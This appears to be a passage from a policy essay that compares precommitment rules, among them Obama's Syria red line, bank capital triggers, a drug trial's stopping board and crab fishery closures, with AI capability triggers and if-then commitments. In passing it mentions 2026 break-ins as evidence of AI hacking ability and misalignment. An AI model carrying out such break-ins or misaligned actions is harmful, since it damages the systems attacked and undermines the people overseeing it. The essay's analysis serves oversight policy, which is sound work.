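On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, he drew a "red line" at "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his "calculus" and have "enormous consequences". He didn't say how many weapons made "a whole bunch" or what the consequences would be. The press still reported it as a red line for military intervention, for example in the Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012).

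Obama, advised by intelligence agencies, would have to decide whether Syria had crossed the line and what to do about it. In June 2013, his administration concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more support for the Syrian opposition. On 21 August, an attack near Damascus killed far more people. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas H. Ilves of Estonia* (2013), Obama said that his government had "high confidence" that the Syrian regime was responsible and that well over 1,000 people had died.

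The next day, Obama announced that he had decided on a military strike but would first ask Congress to approve it. Many members were opposed. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. By the middle of 2014, it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

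Obama also changed how he described the commitment. PolitiFact notes that in 2012 he spoke only of the consequences for American policy, but by 2013 he was stressing that other countries also had a stake in the red line. That September, he said that the world had set it, not him.

Whether the red line failed depends on its purpose. It didn't deter the attack, and the military response that many people expected never came. But the threat of a strike probably helped remove most of a dangerous arsenal, which a strike alone would not have done. The vague wording left Obama free to take that opportunity. It also let him treat the smaller attacks as less than a full breach, which may have encouraged the Syrian government to attempt a larger attack.

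### Comparing the cases

| Case | Does the measure lag? | Who judges | Room to override | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, because bad loans reduce it late | Regulators, partly from banks' own reports | Small, and two agencies must agree to delay a closure | Statute |
| Interest rates | Somewhat, and it can fall for misleading reasons | The Fed | Complete | None |
| Heart drug trial | Yes, because it counts deaths | An independent board | Wide, in both directions | A research plan, with a board that could only recommend |
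| Snow crab | Yes, by a year or more if a survey is missed | Government scientists and the state | Only to be stricter | State regulation |
| Syria | Yes, because it required weapons to be moved or used | The president | Complete | None |

Legal force seems to help most when the required response is painful. Regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action had helped state officials close failing banks despite significant pressure to hold off. The crab closure also went ahead despite its cost to an entire industry. No such law bound the Fed or Obama, and both revised their earlier statements as the decision approached. But these cases differ in too many other ways to prove that the law made the difference.

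The heart drug trial suggests that a body's independence can sometimes make up for its lack of legal power. The board could only recommend stopping the trial, but its recommendation took effect immediately. Its members would not lose money or customers if the trial stopped. Bank regulators were also independent of the banks, yet they often waited to act. So independence may not be enough if a body faces criticism for acting early and has no duty to do so.

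A rule can stay flexible without allowing retreat if officials may depart from it only to be stricter. Alaska's department can close a fishery that meets the threshold but can't open one that doesn't. Bank regulators can treat a bank as if it had less capital than it does if its practices are unsafe. Anthropic can pause when its policy doesn't require it, but there is no outside limit on the company's power to loosen the policy, which a one-way rule would also need.

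AI capability triggers have one advantage over most of these rules, which is that they are meant to give a warning before any harm occurs. The trial's boundary, by contrast, depended on deaths. In this respect, a capability test is more like a count of bad loans than a capital ratio. Bad loans are a useful warning because GAO could show that they predict bank failures, but it is much harder to show that a capability test predicts a disaster.

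### How AI differs

The first difficulty is that people disagree about what to measure. Accountants have rules for measuring capital and doctors agree on what a death is, even though bankers argue over the value of a loan and the heart trial's death count changed as late reports came in. AI developers have no standard unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials and trials on computers gave very different results, so a rule would have to specify which kind of trial counts.

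AI developers usually run and interpret their own tests, whereas crabbers don't conduct the survey that decides whether they can fish. Banks also supply much of the data that their regulators use, but bank examiners have a legal right to inspect the books. METR, which evaluates AI models, has no such right at AI companies.

Finally, people setting triggers for AI have few past events to calibrate them with. GAO had 295 bank failures to study, so it could calculate, for example, that a large increase in a bank's bad loans (one standard deviation) raised its chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Regulators can use such figures to decide how many false alarms to accept. No AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that if-then commitments are meant to prevent, so nobody can calculate how often a model's high score on a biology test precedes one.

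The snow crab survey began in 1975, but even with more than four decades of data, managers did not foresee the population's collapse. The safe record of earlier AI models doesn't help much either in predicting how new ones will behave, because each generation can do things the last could not.

Smaller incidents can partly make up for the lack of larger ones to learn from. The break-ins of 2026 give developers some real events to compare with their tests of hacking ability and misalignment, much as regulators can learn from the failure of a small bank. The break-ins help little with biological weapons, where developers would have to set the trigger without having seen the event it is supposed to predict.
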